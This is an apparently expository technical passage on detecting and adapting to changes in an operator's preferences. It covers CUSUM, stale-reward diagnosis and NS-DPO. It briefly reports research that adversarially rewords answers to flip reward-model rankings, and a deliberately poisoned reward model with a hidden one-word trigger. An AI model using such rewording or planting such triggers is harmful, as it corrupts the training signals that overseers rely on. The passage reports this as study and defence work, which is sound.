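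Even clear evidence helps little if the mode changes before the system can act on it. Suppose the system sets this week's schedule from last week's choice alone, and the firm is equally likely to be in either mode. With a 10% weekly chance of a switch, the system picks the right schedule 80% of the time. With a 30% chance it is right 65% of the time, and with a 50% chance it does no better than chance guessing. Knowing last week's mode with certainty would raise the first two figures only to 90% and 70%. A firm that changes its priorities this often would do better to state them each week.

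### A mode missing from the set

The correction step divides by the total over the known modes, so their probabilities always add up to 1, even if none of them fits the choices well. Suppose the firm has adopted an emissions cap that the model doesn't include, and A and B pollute equally, so the firm now picks each schedule half the time. If the filter starts at even odds and is updated on four choices in a week, there is a 62.5% chance that it will end up assigning at least 98% probability to either economy or speed, although the firm is in neither mode.

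The false belief also makes the system less likely to ask. At 98%, the value-of-information formula puts the value of an answer at only 0.04 points, because it includes only the modes on the list.

Anschel and Keren tested this problem directly. They simulated a simple world with two destinations, then removed the traveller's true destination from the list, leaving the other one and two that were off the traveller's path. The table gives results at the end of 200 journeys. Lower figures are better because every remaining answer was wrong.

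| Method | Average probability of the top destination | Journeys where it reached 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Kalman filter for each destination | 100% | 100% |
| Particle filter | 82% | 38% |
| WoRD | 80% | 3% |

The Kalman filters, which follow a fixed model of movement, always gave a wrong answer with certainty. WoRD's confidence rarely reached 90%, but its average was barely lower than that of the particle filter, which represents the belief by a large set of weighted guesses. A system that acted at 80% confidence, as Huang and colleagues' robot does, could still often act on a wrong answer from WoRD. The destinations in these tests never changed, so the results do not show how the methods would handle a switch to an unlisted goal.

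Adding many more candidates is not a good solution either. When Anschel and Keren kept the true destinations and added six irrelevant ones, WoRD's accuracy fell from 93% to 75%.

### Adding an "unknown" mode

The designer can instead add an extra mode that stands for "none of the above". The firm might pick A and B equally often in this mode, and the designer might give this mode a starting probability of 10%, with 45% each for economy and speed. The table shows what happens after 12 choices with no change of mode.

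| Choices of B out of 12 | Belief in speed with two modes | Belief in speed with an unknown mode | Belief in the unknown mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Over 99% | 99% | 1% |
| 8 | Over 99% | 57% | 43% |
| 7 | 98% | 15% | 84% |
| 6 | 50% | 2% | 95% |

Including the unknown mode makes almost no difference when the operator chooses B ten times. When the operator chooses B seven times, the model assigns a high probability to the speed mode if the unknown mode is left out, but including it suggests that neither known mode fits.

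*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses a more gradual version of this idea. Its model multiplies the rewards in the softmax choice rule by a number β. A high β means people nearly always choose the best option, while a β of zero means they choose at random. Designers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it together with the person's objective. In one example, a person keeps pushing the robot's arm down to bring the cup it is carrying closer to the table, but the robot has no feature for height above the table. None of its objectives explains the pushes well, so the estimate of β falls and the robot learns less from them.

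An unknown mode has three main drawbacks. It can cause false alarms, because a firm in speed mode will pick B eight times or fewer out of 12 about 4.5% of the time, and the system may then stop unnecessarily. The system also needs a fair amount of evidence before it favors the unknown mode. After four choices, three of them B, it still assigns speed mode a probability of 84%. Finally, the unknown mode has no reward function, so the system can't use it to choose a schedule and has to ask the firm or hand the decision back.

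It will also miss some new objectives. If the firm picks B because B's vans are electric, and those vans are also faster, the firm's choices will look the same as in speed mode until someone offers a fast diesel van. Bobu and colleagues describe this as a basic limit of their method, since a robot can mistake a missing objective for slight noise in a person's behaviour. They expect that only more, and more varied, input from the person can distinguish the two.

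*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick while a language model suggests goals, such as opening the oven. The robot compares the joystick movements with those each goal would require, and starts to help when one goal's probability passes 80%. If the movements go against every goal, the robot hands control back to the person, and the language model uses this information to suggest new goals. The robot also caps each goal's probability at 95%, so a few contrary movements are enough to change its estimate.

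Twelve people tried the arm, and 11 preferred it to the three alternatives, including unaided steering. They succeeded about as often as with unaided steering and took about as long, but spent less of that time using the joystick. The study compared complete systems, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from handing back control.

Knowing about a new goal is also of limited use until the system learns how to serve it. When a task was unfamiliar, participants had to do all of it themselves the first time, and the robot learned from their example how to help. Similarly, the dispatch system could add an emissions mode to its list as soon as a manager mentioned the cap, but it would still need new comparisons to learn how much extra cost or delay the firm would accept to meet the cap.

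## Detecting that a learned reward is stale

A belief filter assigns probability only to the modes on its list, so engineers need a separate test of whether the learned reward still predicts the operator's choices. If the system has a switching utility model, they should test the whole model's predictions, because an operator's switch from economy to speed does not make the model stale if the model allows for that switch. The examples below use the simpler case of a dispatch system that has learned only the economy reward.

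### Comparing predictions with choices

The test has four steps:

1. Before each comparison, record the probability that the reward gives to each answer.
2. After the firm answers, calculate the *log-loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer.
3. Compare the average log-loss with the average expected if nothing has changed.
4. Raise an alarm if the gap is too large to be chance.

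The economy reward gives A a probability of 0.88 and B a probability of 0.12, so the log-loss is 0.13 when the firm chooses A and 2.13 when it chooses B. While the firm is in economy mode, the average log-loss is 0.88 × 0.13 + 0.12 × 2.13 = 0.37. If the firm moves to speed mode, the average rises to 0.12 × 0.13 + 0.88 × 2.13 = 1.89.

The expected log-loss depends on which schedules the operator is asked to compare. Even a perfect reward gives a log-loss of 0.69 when two schedules are equally good, so the average will rise if engineers start asking about closer alternatives. They should calculate the expected loss for the questions they asked. They also need fresh comparisons, because they fitted the reward to the old ones.

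Suppose the engineers collect 20 comparisons and raise an alarm if the firm picks B at least six times. A firm still in economy mode will do this only 2.5% of the time. But that figure applies to a single check, and repeating the check after every answer makes a false alarm more likely. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect on scores from an AI judge, a language model that rates another system's answers. A standard test with a nominal 5% error rate, rerun on a rolling window after each new observation, gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, and on 67% of such streams in a second dataset.

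### A running sum of evidence

*CUSUM*, short for "cumulative sum", is a test designed for continuous checking. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial quality control. After each answer a, it updates a running sum W:

$$W_n = \max\!\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{P_{\text{new}}(a_n)}{P_{\text{old}}(a_n)}\right)$$

The logarithm is positive if the new mode predicted the answer better than the old one did. For a switch from economy to speed, each choice of B adds ln(0.88/0.12) = 2, and each choice of A subtracts 2. The sum starts at zero and never goes below it, and the alarm goes off when it reaches 6. In this example, the firm switches to speed mode after the fifth comparison.

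| Comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | A | B | A | A | A | B | B | A | B | B |
| Running sum | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The stray B in the second comparison has no lasting effect, and the alarm comes five comparisons after the switch. Without the floor at zero, the sum would have been −6 at the switch and would only have returned to 0 at the end. After 100 comparisons in economy mode, it would average about −152, and the firm would need about 100 comparisons in speed mode to bring it back to 0.

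The average time to an alarm follows from the number of comparisons needed to climb each step of 2. If p is the chance of a B, and d₀, d₁ and d₂ are the average numbers needed to climb from 0 to 2, from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 6, then

$$d_0 = \frac{1}{p} \qquad\qquad d_k = \frac{1 + (1-p)\,d_{k-1}}{p}$$

In speed mode, p is 0.88, and the test detects the switch after an average of about 3.7 comparisons (1.14 + 1.29 + 1.31 for the three steps). In economy mode, p is 0.12, and the test gives a false alarm on average about once every 607 comparisons (8.4 + 70.4 + 528.4), or once in nearly 12 years at one comparison a week.

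*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the theory behind such tests. For a given rate of false alarms, a slight variant of CUSUM has the shortest possible average detection delay in the worst case. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that their probabilities before and after the change are known exactly. An engineer can't take either assumption for granted with a real operator.

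### Setting the threshold

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection.

| Threshold | Average comparisons to detect the switch | Average comparisons between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 79 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 607 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 4,520 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 33,440 |

From a threshold of 4 upwards, each increase of 2 adds about 1.3 comparisons to the delay but makes false alarms more than seven times rarer. The added delay agrees with a formula in the survey by Xie and colleagues. When false alarms are rare, the delay is roughly the logarithm of the interval between them, divided by the average evidence that each comparison supplies after the change. Here that average is 1.52, so raising the threshold by 2 adds 2/1.52 = 1.3 comparisons.

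The best threshold depends on the losses from false alarms and from late detection. Suppose the firm answers one comparison a week and switches objectives after about 200 weeks. A false alarm wastes 5 points' worth of managers' time, and a stale reward loses 2 points a week. The expected total loss is then about 18 points with a threshold of 4, 9 with a threshold of 6, and 10 with a threshold of 8.

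The average also doesn't show how often false alarms come early. A test that gave a false alarm at the first comparison half the time, and otherwise at the 1,213th, would also average 607. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) analyses a class of tests that rule this out. An *e-detector* is a running score that never goes below zero. If nothing has changed, then whenever the engineers stop, the score's expected value is at most the expected number of observations so far. If they raise the alarm when the score reaches b, false alarms are at least b observations apart on average, and the chance of one within the first t observations is at most t/b.

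The firm's CUSUM test is equivalent to a test of this form with b = e⁶ ≈ 403, so the chance of a false alarm in the first 52 comparisons is at most 13%. The actual chance is about 8%.

### When the new mode is unknown

CUSUM needs predictions from both the old and the new mode, but a firm may develop objectives that the engineers never listed. A test built to detect speed mode still responds to some other changes, but more slowly. The alarm takes 12 comparisons on average if the firm becomes indifferent between A and B, and 59 if the gap in A's favour shrinks from 2 to 1. The longer delay does no harm while the system only chooses between A and B, since A is still the better schedule, but it could matter for decisions where cost and speed are more evenly balanced.

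Xie and colleagues describe two ways to detect a change when the new mode is unknown. The *generalized likelihood ratio* method calculates the evidence for every candidate mode and uses the highest value. The *mixture* method uses a weighted average of the evidence across the candidates. Both usually have to revisit old observations at every step, so analysts often limit the calculation to a window of recent observations.

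With a short list of candidates, engineers can run one CUSUM test for each. Three tests are more likely to give a false alarm than one, but raising each threshold by ln 3 (about 1.1) keeps the same guaranteed minimum of 403 comparisons between false alarms.

A test for a stale reward should check for changes in log-loss in both directions. If the utility gap in A's favour grows from 2 to 4, the firm picks A 98% of the time and the old reward's average log-loss falls from 0.37 to 0.16. The reward is out of date, but a test that checks only for worse predictions will miss the change. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2017) uses two running sums, one to detect an increase and one to detect a decrease.

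Errors in the old reward can make false alarms much more frequent. If the engineers learned a gap of 2 but the true gap was always 1, the test with a threshold of 6 gives a false alarm every 59 comparisons instead of every 607. *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media* (2016) describes knowing the earlier utility function as a critical assumption of CUSUM. Its alternative is a revealed-preference test, which checks whether people's choices are consistent with maximizing some utility function, without specifying the function in advance.

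*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) offers another method, which limits false alarms without requiring exact probabilities for either period. For example, engineers could assume only that a firm in economy mode picks B at most 20% of the time. The false-alarm limit then holds for any true rate up to 20%. Detection takes longer, however, because the test has to treat a moderate number of B answers as normal.

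### Why a stale reward can stay invisible

Like a belief filter, these tests get no information from choices that the old and new rewards predict equally well. Suppose the dispatch system offers managers two versions of schedule A, with different driver rotas but the same cost and speed. Economy mode and speed mode both give each version a probability of 0.5, so each answer adds ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 to the running sum, and no number of such answers can set off the alarm. The system also gets no evidence if it runs schedule A every week without asking the managers anything.

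Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, define the equivalent problem for machines. A joint may lose power without affecting the robot's current task if that task hardly uses the joint. They call a fault *dormant* when everything the robot observes has the same probability with the fault as without it. Waiting longer won't reveal such a fault, so the robot has to make movements that test the joint. Their method runs a limited number of tests before anyone has chosen the next task, then decides for each possible task whether to use an adjusted plan or a safe fallback.

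Preferences can be dormant in the same sense. A new concern about emissions might not affect the firm's choices until it had to decide which vans to buy.

The remedy is to reserve some decisions for informative comparisons, such as a direct choice between A and B. If one decision in ten is such a comparison, the average detection delay grows from 3.7 decisions to about 37. False alarms also become rarer, at about one in every 6,070 decisions, because only the comparisons can cause them. Ramdas makes this precise with an "exposure clock", which counts observations collected instead of time elapsed.

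The right share depends on how much of managers' time each comparison takes. The table assumes that this time is worth 0.5 points per comparison, that a stale reward loses 2 points per decision, and that the firm switches objectives once in 100 decisions.

| Share of decisions with a comparison | Average delay, in decisions | Points lost to delay | Points lost to answering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
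| 10% | 37 | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| 25% | 15 | 30 | 12.5 | 42 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| 100% | 3.7 | 7 | 50 | 57 |

One comparison in ten is too few under these assumptions, but it would be close to the best share for a firm that switched only once in 2,000 decisions.

*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) studies a learner that repeatedly picks two options and sees which one wins. One of the paper's algorithms sets aside a fixed share of its steps to test every pair of options in turn. For each pair, it compares the older half of a window of results with the newer half, and if they differ too much, it restarts learning from scratch. It needs no model of the old or new preferences. But ten schedules make 45 pairs, so if the firm set aside one decision in ten for testing, it would compare any given pair only once in 450 decisions. A reward computed from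 features such as cost and speed needs fewer tests, because one comparison gives information about many pairs.

*DARLING* (2026) applies the same idea to systems whose actions change their surroundings. It takes randomly chosen actions at regular intervals and runs change detectors on the results. A dispatch system would do better to ask the operator about a schedule than to run a randomly chosen one.

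Managers' overrides are easier to collect than direct comparisons, but they are weaker evidence. Suppose that managers override schedule A in 20% of weeks when the firm is in speed mode and 2% of weeks when it is in economy mode. Each week then provides about a fifth as much evidence of a switch as a direct comparison would, mostly because busy managers often let a poor schedule run.

Engineers can combine evidence from overrides and direct comparisons. *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (2025) presents a version of CUSUM that switches between two experiments of different quality while staying within a cost limit. It starts with the better experiment in case the change comes early. Similarly, the dispatch system could rely on overrides until the overrides suggest a change, then ask for direct comparisons.

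### Watching the reward itself

Some detectors look for changes in the reward a system receives rather than in its predictions. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) tested one called Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR) in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. PPR averages the total reward of the last eight episodes (complete attempts at a task), measures how sharply this average is moving, and tests whether recent movements differ from earlier ones.

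The researchers tried it on two simulated agents that had to cooperate. A speaker saw the colour of the goal and sent a message to a listener, which had to move to the landmark of that colour. Halfway through 40,000 episodes of training, the researchers changed either the reward, so that a different landmark became the target, or the landmarks' colours. The table gives averages over three runs in which the reward changed.

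| Detector | Delay, in episodes | Alarms before the change | Repeat alarms after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | 251 | 11 | 11 |
| Average reward only | 104 | 298 | 286 |
| Unprocessed reward | 18,424, in the one run that detected it | 0 | 0 |

The results for the change of colours were similar, with a delay of 262 episodes for PPR. Using only the average reward was faster but produced so many false alarms that an operator would soon ignore them. One likely reason is that each average shares seven of its eight episodes with the one before, whereas the statistical test is designed for independent observations.

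PPR was also sensitive to its settings. Averaging ten episodes instead of eight raised the detection delay for the colour change from 262 to 1,100. The researchers compared settings on the same three runs they used for the main colour-change results, so those results may somewhat overstate how well PPR performs.

A more basic limitation is that watching the reward can detect a switch only if the operator supplies the reward, for example through weekly satisfaction ratings. The simulated environment gave agents the new reward as soon as the objective changed, so their scores could reveal the change. The dispatch system calculates its own score from the economy reward, so that score cannot reveal a switch.

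### Finding the cause of an alarm

An alarm means the reward no longer predicts the recorded answers. Engineers should find out why before changing anything, because only some possible causes make the reward stale.

| Cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The firm's objectives changed | The same managers now answer old questions differently |
| The situation changed | Managers answer old questions as before, but the schedules now have different results |
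| A different person is answering | The change began with a new manager, and the previous one still answers as before |
| Someone tampered with the feedback | Managers do not recognize the answers in the record |
| The reward model was never stable | Its ranking changes when engineers reword the same options |

Repeating old questions is useful here if they state the full circumstances, such as each schedule's cost and expected share of late deliveries. Suppose roadworks make schedule A so slow that even a firm in economy mode prefers B. A reward that scores the schedules by name would then look stale, although the firm values cost and speed as before. If managers still pick A when the question gives the old delivery times, the system's information about the schedules needs updating.

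One repeated question is not enough, because the answer could be noise. Assuming that managers answer each question afresh, the engineers can repeat five such questions, go by the majority, and mistake economy for speed, or the reverse, only about 1.4% of the time.

Kolpaczki and colleagues give the example of a music service whose user seems to change taste abruptly because two people share an account. A firm's two managers may likewise have different priorities, and the engineers can check for this by recording who gave each answer. The system will then need to be told which manager speaks for the firm, since no statistical test can settle that. Detecting deliberate tampering requires comparing the stored answers with an independent record.

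The answers may also come from an AI judge that its supplier updates without notice. Li proposes having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of *anchors*, items that people scored before monitoring began. A decline in the monitored product cannot affect these items, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human scores indicates that the judge has changed.

Li tested this with 200 anchors, scoring one after every five new items, and changed the judge partway through each run. When a different version of the model replaced the judge, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another, and missed the change in the other 10. But the new judge was more lenient than the original, and the main monitor checked only for falling scores, so the method was unlikely to attribute the change to the product. A stricter scoring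 prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores. The method still identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in all 120 on the second.

The anchors have to reveal a change in the judge before the main monitor attributes it to the product, or soon afterwards. In another test, with an artificial drop in scores, Li used only 50 anchors and scored one after every 20 items. The method then attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed. A firm using a similar check should therefore repeat its old questions often enough to detect such a change in time.

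### Reward models that were never stable

A reward model that reads text may rank two options correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another that means the same. This can look like a change in the operator's preferences. Suppose the delivery firm adopts a new template for describing schedules, and the new wording reverses the model's ranking in 40% of comparisons. The average log-loss jumps from 0.37 to 0.97 that day. A CUSUM test that counts answers against the model's ranking would raise an alarm after about 18 comparisons, even though the firm's preferences have not changed.

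*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) measured how easily such reversals occur in four reward models. The researchers took pairs of answers that a model ranked correctly and changed the wording without changing which answer a person should prefer. In one method, a language model repeatedly rephrased the words that most affected the reward. In another, the researchers added a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one. The table gives the share of correct rankings that each method reversed on a set of conversations about harmful requests.

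| Reward model | Reversed by rephrasing | Reversed by added phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, based on Llama 3.1 | 41% | 36% |
| Skywork, based on Qwen3 | 38% | 33% |
| Beaver | 53% | 76% |
| Deliberately poisoned model | 31% | 27% |

In one pair, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The better answer suggests breathing exercises or mindfulness as another way to deal with stress, and the worse one approves of the drinking. Rephrasing both answers made the model prefer the worse one. The poisoned model also had a hidden trigger: adding a single word to the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct rankings.

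An ordinary change of template would probably reverse far fewer rankings, because the researchers were searching for wording that would reverse them. The rephrasing continued for up to 15 rounds, until the ranking flipped, and they tried up to five pairs of added phrases. Still, the figures show that a wrong prediction is weak evidence that the operator has changed unless the wording has stayed the same.

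The researchers also trained a classifier to recognize reversals from the model's internal activity. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses this activity as many features, few of which are active at once. On the harmful-request conversations, the classifier identified rephrased pairs with 92% to 95% accuracy, while one using the unprocessed activity did little better than guessing. But when a different language model did the rephrasing, accuracy for the Llama-based model fell from 95% to 73%, so the classifier had partly learned the style of one rewriter.

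For the delivery firm, a simpler check is to describe each recent pair of schedules in several wordings and score each version with the reward model. If the ranking changes with the wording, the engineers should repair the reward model before drawing any conclusion about the firm. Otherwise, they can rule out this kind of instability and check the other causes.

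## Replacing a stale reward

If the engineers trace an alarm to a real change in the delivery firm's objectives, the dispatch system can return to a stored mode, give old comparisons less weight, restart learning from the date of the change, or pause and ask the firm. The right choice depends on the kind of change.

| Response | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a stored mode | Objectives that come back, such as speed before the holidays | Fails if the objective is new |
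| Give old data less weight | Gradual drift, or a change at an unknown date | Follows a sudden switch slowly and forgets modes that will return |
| Restart from the change | A sudden, lasting change with a known date | Discards old data that still hold |
| Pause and ask | A new objective, or a change with an unclear cause | Takes managers' time and delays decisions |

### Discounting compared with a stored mode

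Suppose the firm has been in economy mode for years and then moves to speed mode. If each new comparison multiplies the weight of all older ones by 0.9, the share of the total weight that belongs to the new data after n comparisons is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

This is 19% after two comparisons, 47% after six and 52% after seven. The two modes have equal and opposite preferences between A and B, so the fitted reward favours A on average until the seventh comparison. Even then, the gap in B's favour is close to zero, and it takes 16 comparisons to reach 1, half its true size.

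A system that has stored the speed reward only has to recognise when it applies. With the belief filter described earlier and a 10% weekly chance of a switch, two choices of B raise the probability the system assigns to speed mode to 88%. At one comparison a week, the firm loses about 4 points to the delay if the system has a stored mode, and about 14 if it uses discounting.

A smaller factor speeds up discounting but makes the estimate noisier. The last two columns of the table describe a long period in which the firm stays in one mode.

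| Factor | Comparisons until new data have half the weight | Equally weighted comparisons that would be as precise | Typical error in the estimated share of A answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 19 points |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 11 points |
| 0.9 | 7 | 19 | 7 points |
| 0.95 | 14 | 39 | 5 points |
| 0.99 | 69 | 199 | 2 points |

How much weight old data deserves varies a lot. *WASP* (2026) gave a language model different parts of a user's history and measured how well it predicted that user's later writing. The most recent part helped most. The oldest part kept about half of the advantage over a stranger's history on one dataset, but only 7% on another. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examined 1,554 sustained patterns of interest among real users and classed 13% as diminishing. A system should reduce the weight of old signals for these interests, but discounting everything at one rate would also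 weaken the evidence for interests that had not faded.

### Restarting from the change

To restart the fit, we have to estimate when the change happened, and the CUSUM test estimates this as the last time its running sum was zero. In the earlier example, that was the fifth comparison, and the next five answers were B, B, A, B and B. A reward fitted to those five alone has a gap of ln 4, or about 1.4, in B's favour. A reward fitted with discounting would still be higher for A at that point.

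A false alarm does more damage when it triggers a restart. The restart keeps only the unusual run of answers that set off the alarm, so the new reward will probably be wrong. Engineers should therefore repeat a few questions to confirm the change before they discard anything.

Restarts also lose information that is still correct. Suppose the reward covers damaged parcels, which the firm dislikes equally in both modes. A restart erases this information, and the system will not relearn it until the firm compares schedules with different damage rates. Keeping a copy of the old reward avoids part of the problem, and the copy can serve as a stored mode if the firm goes back to economy in January.

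Systems that choose actions by reading a record of past results, instead of fitting a reward, also need a kind of restart. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) points out that behaviour that was optimal before a reward switch can mislead such a system afterwards, especially if it was trained to imitate successful histories.

### When to pause

If the firm has a new objective, such as an emissions cap, no stored mode fits and there is little new data to learn from. Managers can explain what has changed, whether they expect the change to last, and which of their old preferences still apply. Engineers can also use those answers to choose among the other responses.

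Suppose managers schedule by hand for a week while they answer, which uses time worth 1 point. A wrong guess about the new objective would lose 2 points a week for seven weeks, or 14 points. Pausing is then worth it if the chance of guessing wrong is above 1 in 14, or about 7%.

### Non-stationary preference optimisation

Son and colleagues began the work on discounting old preferences when training language models. They adapted *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function. DPO instead bases an answer's reward on the change in its probability. The reward for answer a is τ log(π(a)/π₀(a)), where π(a) and π₀(a) are the probabilities that the trained model and a fixed reference model give that answer, and τ is a constant.

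Ordinary DPO assumes that this reward never changes. Son and colleagues add a date to the softmax choice rule:

$$P(\text{A over B at time } t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_t(A) - R_t(B))}}$$

Their method, NS-DPO, estimates the latest reward, R at time T, by minimizing the discounted loss

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1}\, \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_T(a_i) - R_T(a_i'))}}$$

Here, a is the answer the person preferred, a′ is the rejected one, t is the date of the comparison, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

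Son and colleagues prove a limit on *regret*, which here is the expected reward lost by using the trained model instead of the best one for today's preferences. If d is the number of parameters, n is the number of comparisons, and B is an upper limit on how far the true parameters move in total, then

$$\text{regret} = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{d\,\sqrt{B}}{n^{1/4}}\right) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}$$

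The symbol Õ means "at most proportional to, ignoring logarithms". γ should be smaller when there is more drift, and quadrupling the drift doubles the limit. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas methods for fixed rewards typically need only four times as many. The paper's conclusion describes its rate as matching stationary methods, but the rate it matches is slower than the typical one and applies to noisy preference labels.

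The proof assumes a simple class of models, comparisons from every period, and a value of B that the engineer knows in advance.

The first experiment used artificial data with 20 comparisons in each of 100 periods. The true reward stayed fixed for a third of the time, moved gradually for a third, and then stayed fixed again. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of the final preferences correctly for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, so the exact choice mattered little. The formula gives about 0.94 for this case. A *sliding window*, which uses only the most recent periods, was more sensitive to its length. It worked best with a window of 33 periods, about the length of the final stable stretch.

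The researchers then trained a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In one test, the preferences moved gradually from survey opinions in the United States to those in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO was over 60% accurate on the final opinions, against about 55% for methods that weighted all the data equally. Giving ordinary DPO the date of each comparison made no meaningful difference. In another test, the preferred answers changed gradually from the most helpful to the safest, and NS-DPO was more than 10 points more accurate than DPO.

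The largest gap, 20 points, came from sudden switches late in the record. If the switch comes at period 81 of 100, the new data make up 20% of the record, but a γ of 0.95 gives them about 65% of the weight. NS-DPO and DPO performed about equally well when 70% or fewer of the labels changed. NS-DPO also matched DPO when nothing changed, so using it unnecessarily did no harm in these tests.

But for the sudden switches between helpfulness and safety, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the switch. An engineer working with a real operator would usually have to estimate that date first. Son and colleagues also suggest discounting the data on both sides of a chosen date. This would let the delivery firm's engineers recover last January's economy reward from a record that included later weeks when the firm prioritized speed.

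### Work since 2024

In March 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* still listed preferences that change over time as a topic for future research. Several groups have since looked for alternatives to one fixed discount.

*What Makes LLMs Effective Sequential Recommenders?* (2025) uses a slower form of forgetting. It divides the strength of a preference by the square root of its age to set how far apart two items' scores should be. A preference that is 100 steps old keeps a tenth of its strength, whereas a factor of 0.9 per step would leave about 0.003%. This should suit preferences that fade but may return.

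The formula for γ requires a known limit on drift. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) describes an earlier approach called "bandit-over-bandit" that avoids this requirement. One learner uses a sliding window, and a second learner adjusts the window's length according to the results.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) presents versions of DPO that don't use dates. They train a model to do well on the worst case among preferences close to those in the data. This could protect against a modest shift in any direction. It is less suited to a reversal like the delivery firm's, because a policy that compromises between economy and speed is not the best one for either.

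*PEARL* addresses changes that affect only some preferences. It predicts each user's rating of an option and tracks its uncertainty separately for each direction in feature space. When a prediction is less accurate than the recent average for that user, the method increases its uncertainty only along the features of the option just shown. It then tries more options that differ in those features. For the delivery firm, an unexpected rating of a fast schedule would lead the system to test the trade-off between cost and speed again, without erasing what it knew about damaged parcels.

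*PEARL* tests this by choosing among answers from 21 language models for 1,500 users, some of whose preferences are reversed partway through. Its method scored 4 points higher on a 100-point scale than a learner that always showed its current best guess, and 3 to 10 points higher than sliding windows and discounting. A fixed reward scored 48, below the 54 from choosing at random. The trigger fired in about 40% of interactions, which would be far too often for an alarm, but here a false trigger only causes some extra exploration.

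Exploration helps a system gather the evidence it needs to replace an old estimate. *PREFER* (2026) summarises product reviews according to what each user cares about. When a simulated user's main interest moved from one aspect to another, the estimates lagged behind the change, but the version that chose evidence partly at random recovered better than one that did not.

With large models, storing a mode is harder than saving a few weights. *LifeAlign* (2025) compresses earlier preferences into a long-term memory and trains on new ones in a way meant to preserve the old ones. Earlier preferences may not always need this protection. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models on several objectives in turn and found that later training sometimes weakened earlier preferences, sometimes left them unchanged and sometimes strengthened them. The effect depended on how the objectives were related,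 how strong the training signal was and the order of training. Engineers should test an old mode before they rely on it again.

### Switching dueling bandits

In a *dueling bandit* problem, a system repeatedly shows a person two options and learns which one they prefer. It has to find the best option while showing as few bad ones as possible. In the switching version, the preferences can change at unknown times.

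The usual benchmark is the *Condorcet winner*, an option that would beat every other more than half the time. If w is the winner at time t, i and j are the two options shown, and P is the probability at that time that the first option beats the second, the *dynamic regret* is

$$\sum_t \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P_t(w_t, i_t) + P_t(w_t, j_t) - 1\right]$$

Kleine Buening and Saha (2022) show in *ANACONDA* why the benchmark has to change with the preferences. Suppose the delivery firm spends 50 weeks in economy mode and 50 in speed mode, and the system always offers A. The regret is zero compared with the best single schedule for the whole period, because always offering B would have done no better. The regret is 50 × 0.38 = 19 compared with the winner in each week.

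In *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gupta (2021) first proved how small this regret can be. They run two copies of a learning algorithm against each other. Each copy picks an option and gives more weight to options that win. After every round, it also gives every option a small share of the total weight, so one that has lost for months can recover soon after it starts winning.

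With K options, T rounds and S switches, a system that knows S in advance can keep regret to at most order √(SKT), and no method can do better in general. If the system doesn't know S, the bound grows in proportion to S instead of √S, so nine switches multiply it by nine instead of three. For gradual drift with total size V, the best rate is V^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3).

Kolpaczki and colleagues propose a detect-and-restart algorithm called Beat the Winner Reset. In each round, a champion faces one challenger until either has won a set number of duels. This target rises after each round the champion wins and returns to its starting value when the champion loses. With the delivery firm's 88% preferences, the target is 5 wins at first and 12 in a champion's tenth round. If the firm switched to speed at that point, B would need about 14 comparisons to replace A.

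This algorithm requires as input the smallest margin by which a winner beats another option, but not the number of switches. Its guarantee also covers only *weak regret*, which counts only the better of the two options shown. This measure suits a music service that offers two songs, but not the delivery firm, which can run only one schedule. The researchers handle regret that counts both options with the method described earlier, which makes regular test comparisons.

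### Which shifts a system can track

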